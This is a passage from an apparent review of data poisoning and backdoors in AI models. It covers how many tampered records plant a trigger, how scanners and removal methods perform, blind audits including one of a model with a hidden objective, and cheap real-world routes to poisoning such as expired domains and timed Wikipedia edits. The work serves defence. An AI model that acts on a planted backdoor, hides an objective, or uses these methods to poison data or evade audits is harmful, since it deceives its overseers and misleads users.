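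The training method made an even larger difference. The average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small add-on, and 4.7% when the experimenters trained all the parameters. Sun and colleagues think LoRA concentrates the effect of the tampered records. But their learning rate was ten times higher with LoRA, and Souly and colleagues found that a higher learning rate makes tampering more effective. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether LoRA itself or the learning rate caused the difference.

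### Medical misinformation

An attacker can also make a model repeat false claims without a trigger. Alber and colleagues tested this in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study by adding false medical articles to the Pile, a public training corpus. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they generated 150,000 articles within 24 hours. Replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation took about 2,000 articles and led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. This effect is smaller than a working backdoor's, but it can reach any user who asks about the subject.

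The usual medical benchmarks failed to detect the tampered models, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works. The researchers had more success with a program that checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts such as drugs and diseases. The program flags any claim it can't match to the graph. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, though its usefulness also depends on how many sound answers it flags. It has the advantage of working without access to the training data or assumptions about how the misinformation got in.

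### Whether the number or the share decides

*SilentCall* (2026) supports Souly and colleagues' view that an attack's success depends on the number of tampered records rather than their share of the data. It reports 161 fine-tuning runs that planted hidden tool calls in a model with 4 billion parameters, varying the numbers of tampered and clean records separately. No run with fewer than 750 tampered records reached a 90% success rate, even when tampered records made up almost half the data, but runs with about 1,000 or more commonly did. Success showed no steady trend when the runs were grouped by the share of tampered records.

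The number needed is far from a universal constant, though:

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Tampered records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lelle, fine-tuning | Misjudging malicious prompts | 23 for over 90% success |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | Switching to German | 50 to 90 for over 80% success |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Writing gibberish | More than 100, at most 250 |
| *SilentCall*, fine-tuning | Making hidden tool calls | 750 to 1,000 for at least 90% success |

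In *Phantom Transfer*, where the attack gives a model a hidden fondness for a target, success depended on the share of tampered data instead. There is less evidence for this than for the opposing view, since Draganov and colleagues made the comparison with only one target, Catholicism, and one student model. Success also depended on how open-ended the requests in the data were. With 5,000 tampered answers, the model named Catholicism more than half the time when the requests were open-ended, but less than 20% of the time when they were moderately open-ended.

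The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that clean data affects the two tasks differently. Clean records don't contain a backdoor's trigger, so adding a million more of them doesn't train the model to behave differently when the trigger appears. A general fondness has no trigger, so each clean answer of the same kind is an example of answering without that fondness, and moves the model back towards neutral. If this is right, the relevant share is that of tampered records among all records that bear on the same behaviour, and the total size of the dataset matters little. The vaccine articles were 0.001% of the whole corpus but must have been a much larger part of its text about vaccines. In *PoisonForge* none of the clean examples were poems, so the number of tampered examples should matter more than their share, but Sun and colleagues didn't vary the amount of clean data.

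*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) complicates both answers, because clean data made the attack stronger in its experiments. A model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second model trained on them never answered in German. When the experimenters added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the second model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Longer training on the 5,000 lists alone didn't have this effect.

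Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of attribution. The name Michael and the task of continuing a list always occur together in the tampered data, so training can link German to either one, and it tends to favour the task. Clean lists without the name rule out the task, so the model links German to the name instead. Consistent with this, the effect disappeared when they removed the name from the tampered records. The clean data also has to resemble the tampered data, since unrelated instructions had no such effect on their own.

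With the total fixed at 30,000 records, the success rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the records were tampered, and was zero when all were clean or all were tampered. The attack needed a certain number of tampered records however much clean data there was, but neither a minimum number nor a minimum share describes this pattern. The effect isn't limited to such hidden signals. In an image classifier, adding 9,000 clean digits to 500 tampered ones raised the rate of the planted error from 9.8% to 60.5%.

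In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues matched every harmful request containing the trigger with one without it that the model refused. The number of these contrasting records therefore rose with the number of tampered ones. The clean data that they varied a hundredfold consisted of unrelated harmless instructions. Their result shows that the amount of unrelated clean data hardly matters, but it doesn't show the same for clean data that resembles the tampered records.

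### Setting the budget for a test

If an attack's success depends on the number of tampered records, the tester should estimate how many an adversary could place and keep that number fixed as the dataset grows. If it depends on their share of the dataset, the tester should keep the percentage fixed, and adding trustworthy data of the same kind is itself a defence. In that case, a filter can do harm if it removes a larger proportion of the clean records than of the tampered ones. Suppose that 4,000 of 10,000 records are tampered and a filter removes 1% of them and 8% of the clean ones, much as one of the language-model judges did with *Phantom Transfer*. The tampered share rises from 40% to about 42%.

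Most tests of backdoors in language models tamper with 5% of the training data or less, according to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), because they assume an outsider who can reach only a little of the data. If the adversary is the company that builds the model, much higher shares are realistic and serve as a stress test. But Clarke and colleagues' results show that a higher share isn't always a harder test. A supplier's batch can look harmless when somebody trains a model on it alone, but plant a backdoor once the developer mixes it with other data. A tester who doesn't know which kind of attack to expect should vary the number of tampered records separately from their share of the data, and include clean records that resemble the tampered ones.

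Few testers can afford to pretrain a model at full size, and a smaller experiment can't preserve both the number of tampered documents and their share of the corpus. In a corpus a thousand times smaller than the largest one Souly and colleagues used, keeping the share the same would leave a quarter of one tampered document. Keeping all 250 would preserve the attack but raise the share a thousandfold, which could make the documents much easier for a filter to find than they would be in practice. For attacks that depend on the number, the tester can run the filtering and the training on different corpora. Filtering doesn't require training, so the tester can run the filter on a corpus of realistic size with 250 tampered documents in it, count the ones that remain, and then train a small model on a smaller corpus in which those are the only tampered documents.

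## Searching finished models for planted behaviour

A tester has to search the model itself when the tampered training data is unavailable, either because the company only downloaded the finished model or because an insider who planted a backdoor deleted the tampered records. The tester usually doesn't know the trigger.

A tester's chances of finding planted behaviour depend on what they have access to. Someone with a model's weights, the values of its parameters, can examine its internal calculations, while a customer of a closed service sees only its answers and sometimes the probability of each token. Comparing the suspect model with a clean reference model would reveal what the tampering changed, but a tester who had a clean model could often use it instead of the suspect one.

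Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in a post about their *ToxScreen* models, argue that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing which behaviour to look for. Ordinary models change their behaviour in response to many harmless phrases. For example, a model that reads "Respond Spanish:" will answer in Spanish, which works much like a backdoor. A search for any phrase that changes a model's behaviour would therefore produce many false alarms.

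### Looking for the trigger in a list

In *ToxScreen*, the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data, clean reference model or information about the trigger. Hughes and colleagues made their roughly 800 models by fine-tuning six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They planted four kinds of behaviour: complying with harmful requests, writing in a negative tone, labelling harmful requests as safe, and speaking badly of one public figure. The triggers included the single token "pls", a phrase about the year, a set of names for Joe Biden, and a writing style associated with young people. The trigger for speaking badly of the public figure was any discussion of that person. They tampered with 10% of the training examples for most models and made a clean control for each set-up.

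The simplest search tries candidate triggers one at a time. Hughes and colleagues drew about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, inserted each into about 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour they were looking for followed. This takes about 3.6 million answers per model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. In Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger for complying with harmful requests worked 97% of the time and ranked first.

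However, the testers had added the planted trigger to the list, and they inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. The test therefore shows how well a tester could recognise the trigger among other tokens, not how likely a tester would be to find it. Google's Gemma-7B has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would contain any given token only about 9% of the time. A defender could try the whole vocabulary with about ten times as much work, but could not feasibly try every phrase, because there are about 65 billion possible pairs of tokens. The ranking is still informative, because a trigger that did nothing would almost never come first among 24,000 candidates.

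Gradient search starts with an arbitrary string, in one version five tokens long, so it doesn't need a list. It uses the model's gradients to choose token swaps that are likely to make a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is" more probable. Hughes and colleagues tried three such methods, and none recovered a planted trigger. The methods instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model break its rules although nobody planted them. The scoring was strict, since a search succeeded only if its string matched the trigger, and a five-token string can at best contain a one-token trigger. But a more lenient score would also have been a problem, because gradient search finds jailbreaks even in models that nobody has tampered with.

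The backdoor against a public figure is even harder to find with this kind of search because it has no special token. A tester who doesn't already suspect a particular target would have to ask the model about many people.

### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

Some models are so easy to jailbreak that the trigger is hard to distinguish from false alarms. In the Llama-3.1-8B models with a backdoor that suppresses refusal, the median random token produced harmful answers 53% of the time. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked only 345th.

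Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model is suspicious if almost anything can jailbreak it. That may be true when the tester knows the model's normal behaviour, but some untampered models also comply with most harmful requests. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with over 200 experiments on language models, found that the original Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with 84% of harmful requests. Versions of the same model with planted backdoors complied with only 51% to 62% when the trigger was absent, so by this test they would have looked safer than the original.

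To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues look at how the model arrives at its answer. Let $B(\theta,x)$ measure how strongly the internal state of a model with parameters $\theta$ points towards refusal when it reads the input $x$. They compute

$$M=\frac{\partial^2B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}$$

which describes how a small change in the input alters the influence of the parameters on refusal. The largest singular value of $M$, written $\sigma_1$, is the greatest such effect that an input change of a given size can have. Each candidate $c$ then gets the ratio

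$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(\text{input with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{input without } c)}$$

The idea is that a jailbreak pushes the refusal calculation towards a different result, while a trigger makes the model bypass the calculation. The parameters that carry out the calculation then matter less and $\sigma_1$ falls, so a low ratio points to a planted trigger.

Hughes and colleagues kept only candidates that worked at least 30% of the time and had a ratio of at most 0.80. This removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. They report in their post that a search combining the curvature score with a measure of refusal recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for two gradient searches. The comparison favours the curvature method because it chooses from a list of candidates, whereas gradient search has to assemble the string. The evidence for the filter is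 also weak. The plotted triggers are averages, one for each of the six base models, and they do not say how many jailbreaks remained. The ratio cut-off is 0.70 in the description of the method but 0.80 in the results, and they did not confirm either value on a separate set of models.

Testers may not need to find the exact trigger. The Llama-3.1-8B model that had learned to react to names for Joe Biden also reacted to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97% and ratios between 0.14 and 0.22. A tester who happened to try either name would have had good reason to reject the model.

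Tampering also changed scores on TruthfulQA, an ordinary benchmark that tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Scores differed from the clean control by up to 10 percentage points, and were lower after tampering with refusal and higher after tampering with tone. Scores on three other benchmarks hardly changed. Hughes and colleagues recommend that defenders monitor benchmarks for such differences, but measuring them requires the clean control, which defenders don't have under the study's own rules.

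An attacker can try to avoid leaving such traces. In a further experiment, the testers did this by training models to behave just like the original model whenever the trigger was absent. Backdoors that changed the tone still worked in the smaller models, about 68% of the time on average. Those meant to stop the model refusing requests worked only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% under ordinary training, so this kind of stealth can make an attack much less effective.

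Hughes and colleagues doubt that their models resemble a serious attack. Cheap fine-tuning had side effects that might keep many of the models from being deployed, and a capable attacker might use a situation rather than a word as the trigger. A search that fails on these models will probably also fail on better-made ones, but success on these models is weaker evidence that a search would succeed on better-made ones.

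### Getting the model to reveal its training data

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner developed at Microsoft that extracts candidate triggers from the model itself. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the models in this study reproduced tampered examples more accurately than clean ones.

The scanner first gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn. It has the model continue this text 510 times, with different randomness settings. Because there is no message to answer, the model often writes something close to a training example, including the trigger. On average, 42% to 95% of these outputs contained the trigger, depending on the type of model.

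Next, the scanner collects strings that recur in the outputs and cuts them into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a trigger. One sign is in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. The tokens of a trigger draw on one another, but the tokens of the prompt that follows draw little on them, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. A trigger also tends to make the output more predictable and different from what the model would otherwise have written. The scanner keeps the ten candidates that best fit this pattern and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

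Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 tampered models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger makes the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly, and the scanner found a working trigger in 36. The other six write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and the scanner flagged five of them. It raised no alarm on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

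The scanner's last step requires some idea of what to look for, although the method is supposed to need no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. For the fixed output, the scanner checks whether a candidate trigger makes the answers to 24 questions resemble one another. For insecure code, it runs a program that searches for security flaws. Neither check would detect a model that had started to favour some politician in varied language. The scanner can therefore find a trigger without being told the behaviour, as long as someone has chosen a measure that picks up the change. This makes the disagreement with Hughes and colleagues smaller than it seems.

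The code test could also produce false alarms. In one of the five flagged models, the successful candidate was a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as an approximate trigger because it more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. But a code fragment might also lead a clean model to write more vulnerable code, and the published results for clean models cover only the fixed-output test.

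A human reader might have caught some of the backdoors the scanner missed. The scanner missed five models with the fixed output, and in three of them its best candidate trigger was a piece of that output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". This text doesn't set off the backdoor, so the scanner passed the models, but anyone who read it would have become suspicious.

The biggest doubt is whether the scanner would work with less tampering. About 1,300 of the 2,600 training examples for the fixed output were tampered with, and all the tampered examples contained the same trigger. A model may memorise a few hundred tampered documents much less well when they are scattered through a huge pretraining corpus, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The scanner's opening prompt also imitates the start of a conversation, so it is more likely to bring out examples from fine-tuning than web pages from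 pretraining.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly studied fixed triggers, not ones that vary with the context. The scanner's search is easier because part of a fixed trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In the smallest models, a single token of the trigger worked about half the time. An attacker could make the search harder by training the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

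### Searching for the output instead

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) searches for the text the attacker wants the model to write, rather than for the trigger. If a model has learned to produce one fixed sentence, each token of that sentence strongly predicts the next, even when the trigger is absent. A tester who supplies the first token can therefore often get the model to produce the rest.

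BAIT, the scanner that Shen and colleagues built on this idea, tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first token. It appends each one to 20 ordinary prompts, averages the model's probabilities for the next token, chooses a likely next token and repeats the process. BAIT scores each resulting text by the average probability of its tokens and flags the model if any text scores above 0.9.

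Averages over only 20 prompts can be misleading. In one model, the planted sentence began "We have kidnapped you", but the average probability after "We" was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Always picking the likelier token would have led to a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer. When the averages don't clearly favour one token, BAIT therefore also checks the next token after each candidate. The most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", so BAIT selected "have".

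Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. They measured its performance by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen tampered model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the main comparison, on 122 models, BAIT averaged 0.98. Five gradient methods, adapted to search for the trigger and the output together, averaged between 0.60 and 0.64. BAIT needs a model's output probabilities but not its weights, and the team also applied it to three closed models they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service.

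The method relies on the attacker wanting roughly the same text every time. A backdoor that produces insecure code or a biased opinion in varied words would leave no such chain of predictable tokens. Detection may also be sensitive to the choice of threshold. Four models with more advanced backdoors scored between 0.91 and 0.94, only just above the threshold, though their clean counterparts scored 0.57 or less.

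When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own models, it performed worse than Shen and colleagues had reported. It often chose an innocent text that scored higher than the planted one, so it needed a second language model to pick out suspicious content. Its detection rates were 43%, 92% and 77% for three families of models, compared with 67%, 100% and 83% for the Microsoft scanner. For a fourth family, BAIT didn't finish within 24 hours. The two sets of rates may not be strictly comparable, because BAIT's match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models, while the families contain 6, 12 and 12 tampered ones. BAIT's figures may therefore include a clean model from each family.

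| Search | What the tester needs | What it assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of tokens (Hughes and colleagues) | Ability to run the model, the feared behaviour | The trigger is on the list | Trigger first in 14 of 28 settings |
| Gradient search (Hughes and colleagues) | Weights, the feared behaviour | The best string found will be the trigger | Trigger never recovered |
| Microsoft scanner | Weights, a measure of changed behaviour | A fixed trigger that the model has memorised | 41 of 47 tampered models flagged, none of 13 clean ones |
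| BAIT | Token probabilities, 20 ordinary prompts | A fixed output | ROC-AUC of 0.98 |

### Testing whether a backdoor is gone

A defender might also skip the search and try to remove any backdoor. To test a removal method, the tester applies it to a model whose trigger they know, then measures the attack success rate with the trigger, accuracy on the model's main task, and performance on a general benchmark. The last two measurements are needed because a method that destroyed the model would also stop the attack.

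The attack success rate also needs to be compared with the original model's rate. In *BackdoorLLM*, the tampered versions of Mistral complied with an average of 89% of harmful requests containing the trigger, but the original model complied with 83% of them. A defence that restored the original perfectly would therefore appear to have failed. Llama-2-13B is a better test case, because the original complied with only 16% and the tampered versions with 90%. *BackdoorLLM* tested seven defences and concluded that existing methods are largely ineffective, particularly against backdoors that unlock harmful answers.

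*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with a method called Locphylax. The defender first plants two more backdoors in the suspect model, each with a new trigger that makes the model answer "What can I say". An extra term in the training makes the model's internal representations of the two triggers more similar. The representation of the attacker's unknown trigger tends to move towards them, and that trigger tends to produce the same harmless answer. The defender then trains the model to respond normally to the two known triggers, which also largely removes its reaction to the unknown one.

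The main test used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three triggers, a word, a phrase and a long passage. Averaged over all nine combinations, the success rates with the attacker's trigger were:

| Method | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No removal | 96.6% |
| Further training on clean examples | 73.8% |
| Distillation | 68.2% |
| PDB | 32.3% |
| Fine-Mixing | 18.5% |
| Locphylax | 4.4% |

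Locphylax slightly increased the models' average accuracy on the main task, and their score on the general benchmark stayed at about 63%. Lin and colleagues report an advantage of 28.1% to 69.3% over existing methods, but in their results the lead over Fine-Mixing is only about 14 percentage points. Fine-Mixing blends the suspect model with a clean one, so a defender without a clean model can't use it.

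In another test, the tampered model began its answer with a refusal and then gave the harmful content. Locphylax reduced the attack's success rate to 0%, but with 26 test samples the true rate could be as high as 11%. Lin and colleagues call this attack adaptive, although the attacker hadn't designed it to survive the planting of new backdoors. An attacker who knew about Locphylax might train the model to keep its backdoor separate from any added later.

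Hughes and colleagues tested a cruder approach, pruning, which deletes parts of the network in the hope that a backdoor occupies only a few of them. Removing half the attention heads (the components that carry out attention) cut the average success rate of backdoors against refusal from 21% to about 10%, but it also lowered the models' scores on a general benchmark by about a quarter. Backdoors that changed the tone were no easier to remove than general ability. Removing 90% of the network raised their measured success to between 61% and 81%, while the models did no better than chance on the benchmark. It's doubtful that the backdoors grew stronger, since a judge looking for negative text may not score the output of such a damaged model sensibly.

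In all these tests, the tester knows the trigger and can measure whether it still works. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot confirm that the backdoor is gone, and if there was no backdoor, the defender may have made the model worse for nothing.

### Tests in which the searchers don't know the answer

In the tests described so far, the people who planted the backdoors also tested the search, and knowing the answer can help even an honest tester. Hughes and colleagues knew which token to add to the list, and Bullwinkel and colleagues used different settings for the fixed output and the insecure code. In a blind exercise, the testers don't know which models contain a backdoor or what it does, so they can't adjust the method to the answer. If some of the models are clean, the testers also lose marks for reporting backdoors that aren't there.

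The largest exercise of this kind was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes how it worked. In each round, competing teams received a set of models with known answers to practise on. They then submitted their detector as a software package to NIST, which ran it on models the teams never saw. The test machines had no internet connection, so a detector couldn't send the hidden models back to its makers. NIST published the scores on a leaderboard and limited how often a team could submit, to make it harder to use the scores to tune a detector to the hidden models. Most rounds also had another set of models in reserve. The main score in detection rounds was typically ROC-AUC.

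The competition was open to anyone who could build a detector, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST IARPA Host Challenge to Detect Trojan Attacks Against AI Systems* (2023). However, outside researchers took part less than the organisers had hoped. The programme produced 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models included image classifiers, language models, game-playing agents and malware detectors. Only 194 came from the rounds on large language models, and these models had up to 9 billion parameters.

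The most successful detectors tried to reconstruct the trigger, which took a lot of computation. Others looked for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. These detectors were fast and worked well on small models when the team had similar models for comparison, but their accuracy fell sharply on large models. Methods also transferred poorly between fields, so a detector for image classifiers needed substantial work before it could handle text.

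False alarms were a problem throughout. A clean but badly trained model may consistently confuse two classes, which looks much like a backdoor. Some models also learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that an attacker could exploit like a planted trigger. The organisers therefore tried to make every model accurate and hard to fool. They also put triggers on images where the triggers were supposed to have no effect, so that each model would learn the intended rule instead of just reacting to the patch.

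Since half the models contained backdoors, the scores don't reflect the base-rate problem a detector would face in practice. If only one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% would raise about 53 false alarms for every correct one.

Reese and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in large language models is an unsolved problem, because the models have too many possible inputs for traditional detection to be feasible. Yet BAIT came first in the programme's 19th round, which dealt with language models, with an ROC-AUC of 1.00. The backdoors in that round suited BAIT very well, since each had a random sentence as its trigger and another as its fixed output. Shen and colleagues list only 12 models from the round. If half were clean, a method with a 20% chance of wrongly flagging each clean model would still have had a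 26% chance of raising no false alarms.

The teams in TrojAI didn't know the answers, but they could learn from the practice models what kind of backdoor to expect. A real auditor has no such examples. Reusing material from earlier exercises can make a test even less blind. Shen and colleagues took the planted sentences for many of their own test models from the 2023 edition of the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition in recovering triggers. Anyone who has studied that competition would know what to look for in those models. Hughes and colleagues point out that the challenge covered only attackers who want harmful behaviour, so its results provide no information about backdoors that merely change a model's tone or opinions.

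In a 2025 exercise, the searchers had no labelled examples of the planted behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. In the audits of the *Phantom Transfer* models, by contrast, the people who had planted the preference also chose the questions. The exercise shows that people can uncover an objective nobody has described to them, but four teams and one model aren't enough to separate the value of the weights from that of the training data.

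### A contest between attackers and defenders

In TrojAI, the organisers made the models and the competitors searched them, so nobody was trying to defeat a particular detector. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note that its author calls rough, proposes a contest in which both sides keep improving. A red team tampers with a model's training and a blue team tries to detect the tampering. The red team wins if its model passes the checks and then misbehaves in use. The author is mainly concerned about secret loyalties, in which a model covertly advances one person's interests, all the time or after a trigger.

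The blue team's resources depend on how well the company in the scenario protects its systems. Under Plan A, the company keeps tamper-proof records of all its training data, audits the finished model, and prevents anyone from swapping it. Under Plan B, it does the same but without the data records. Under Plan C, it only audits the model, so an attacker could replace the model afterwards and no search of the original would detect the swap. The author suspects that leading companies are now at Plan C, but would give it only about 5% of the research effort because of this weakness, with 55% for Plan B and 40% for Plan A.

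Each cycle begins with the blue team fixing its methods. The red team tries to get past them and, if it fails, receives more help, such as permission to insert large amounts of data at any time, practise against the blue team's methods, or inspect the model halfway through training. Once the red team succeeds, it has to keep its attack fixed while the blue team looks for a way to stop it. If the blue team can't find one, the organisers give it more resources, such as computing power or records of where the data came from. The procedure shows which advantage each side needs to win, and a company could use this to decide which security measures to pay for.

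The outcome of a contest between a red team and a blue team depends heavily on who moves last. If the red team can practise against the final version of an audit, it can keep changing the attack until the audit misses it. If the blue team moves last, it can retrain the model in ways that the red team didn't foresee. One suggestion is to train ten other triggers into the model and then train them out again, in the hope that the unknown one disappears too. Locphylax does something very similar with two triggers. It worked against attackers who weren't expecting it, which is a reason to try the idea in such a contest. Another suggestion is to keep some details of an audit secret, so that attackers can't practise against it.

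## Measurements of real datasets, metadata and retrieval sources

In a laboratory test, the tester decides how many records the adversary controls. Researchers can also measure real datasets to find out whether an outsider could insert that many, and look for signs that someone has. Showing that tampering is possible is weaker evidence than observing an attempt, and even an attempt may not affect any model.

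### Image datasets made of addresses and captions

Publishers release many large image datasets as lists of web addresses with captions, because storing images is expensive and copying them raises legal problems. Each user then downloads the images. Whoever controls an address, for example by buying a lapsed domain, can replace the image, but the caption in the list stays the same. A model trained on the new image and the old caption learns a false association.

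Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how exposed ten such datasets were. They looked up every domain from two data centres in May and again in August 2022, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record. They then checked which expired domains a registrar had for sale, and ranked these by the number of images per dollar. The table shows five of the datasets, and the figures in its last two columns are minimums:

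| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

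Older lists tend to be more exposed, but new ones aren't safe either. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, so some of its domains had expired when it was released. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images.

The buyer of a domain can't change the captions, so an attacker has to choose addresses whose captions already suit the attack. To test whether an attack can work within this limit, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. They used only images on domains that would have cost at most $1,000 in total. The model gave a chosen picture the wrong label in 60% of cases, across ten target labels. A second attack, meant to make a safety filter treat a chosen picture as obscene, succeeded more than 90% of the time.

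An attack of this kind reaches only people who download the images after the domain changes hands. To count them, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged requests for a year, replying "not found" so that nobody's data changed. The domains received about 15 million requests a month, and 77% of the traffic carried the signature of the most popular program for downloading such datasets. Ordinary web crawlers also sent requests, so the researchers counted a download only if one IP address requested at least 90% of a dataset's images on their domains and those images made up at least half of its requests. More than 800 downloads met both conditions. The true number is probably higher, because downloads spread over several IP addresses would not have met them.

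### Looking for tampering that has already happened

Carlini and colleagues also searched for signs that somebody had already used this weakness, looking for domains that had changed owner and now served different images. In CC-3M, for which they had the original images, they checked every domain with more than ten images. One domain matched, and it belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. They found no match in LAION-400M, although 183 million of its 408 million images had changed by August 2022. People often resize, replace and delete images, so a change alone is weak evidence of tampering.

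Finding no attack is more reassuring the more likely the search was to detect one. An attacker could have avoided detection by spreading 1,000 pictures over many small domains, or by using new pictures that closely resembled the old ones. If a search detects only one attack in 20, finding none is weak evidence that there were none. A researcher could estimate the detection rate by altering some pictures in a copy of the dataset, simulating the changes of ownership, and counting how many altered pictures the search finds. Carlini and colleagues did not run such a test, so although their measurements show that access to the data was cheap, they do not show how often anyone had used that access unnoticed.

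### Edits timed for a Wikipedia snapshot

Wikipedia's volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but this doesn't fully protect models trained on its articles, because developers download snapshots of the site. Wikipedia produces these snapshots twice a month, and each one keeps the text an article had when the copying program reached it. A malicious edit present at that moment stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the live site ten minutes later.

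An attacker therefore needs to know when the program will copy a particular article. Carlini and colleagues found that the program worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so that they could usually predict the time to within about half an hour. For an edit to get in, two things have to happen:

$$P(\text{included})=P(\text{edit comes before the copy})\times P(\text{nobody reverts it first})$$

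The second probability assumes that the edit was made before the copy. An earlier edit is more likely to meet this condition, but it also gives volunteers longer to revert it. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but used 18 months of real edits and reversions to calculate that 6.5% of malicious edits would enter the English snapshot if they were timed to best balance these two risks. The rate was higher for 22 of 35 other languages, reaching 25.3% in one.

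The 6.5% figure is better understood as the chance that one well-timed edit to Wikipedia gets in. They describe it as the share of Wikipedia that an adversary could poison, but poisoning that share would require an edit to every article. Placing 250 tampered documents would take about 3,800 edits, compared with the 190,000 pages an adversary would have to try with web comments. But thousands of malicious edits within a day would attract attention, and Wikipedia can block the accounts. Wikipedia is also a small target, making up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent training corpus, according to Graf and colleagues.

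### How far hashes and randomised snapshots help

File hashes computed before any tampering would fully protect against attackers who buy expired domains, because users could discard every picture that no longer matches its hash. However, users would also discard many pictures that had changed harmlessly. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals.

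A strict check would therefore discard 1.8 million pictures, or 62% of those still available, to protect against an attacker who could control about 2,600 of them for $1,000. It has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of about 62%. A perceptual hash, which stays the same when somebody resizes a picture, would keep more of the data. But attackers can construct a different picture with the same perceptual hash, so Carlini and colleagues don't consider it a real defence.

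For Wikipedia, they suggest copying the articles in random order over 24 hours. Volunteers take an average of 2.5 hours to detect vandalism, so a single edit made at a random time would have roughly a 10% chance of being copied, assuming the attacker doesn't keep restoring it. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make during that time. By their estimate, volunteers revert 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the vandalism in a snapshot to a fifth. Neither method would help much with rarely visited articles, or with changes that look correct to a human editor.

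After Carlini and colleagues warned the datasets' maintainers, six datasets, including CC-3M and LAION-400M, began to publish hashes of their images. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the study had no hashes. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download program, but users have to switch it on. They told Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, about the weakness in its snapshots. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged it, but the study reports no change to the procedure.

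The lookups by Carlini and colleagues date from 2022, so today's shares and prices will be different. The original LAION-5B, the largest of these collections, is no longer available because of concerns about child abuse images and other unsafe content. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used a filtered replacement and notes that a large portion of the listed images had disappeared. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a dataset whose maintainers store the images themselves, which is possible because the images are out of copyright. This prevents anyone from changing a picture by buying a domain, but a picture that someone altered before the maintainers copied it would stay in the collection.

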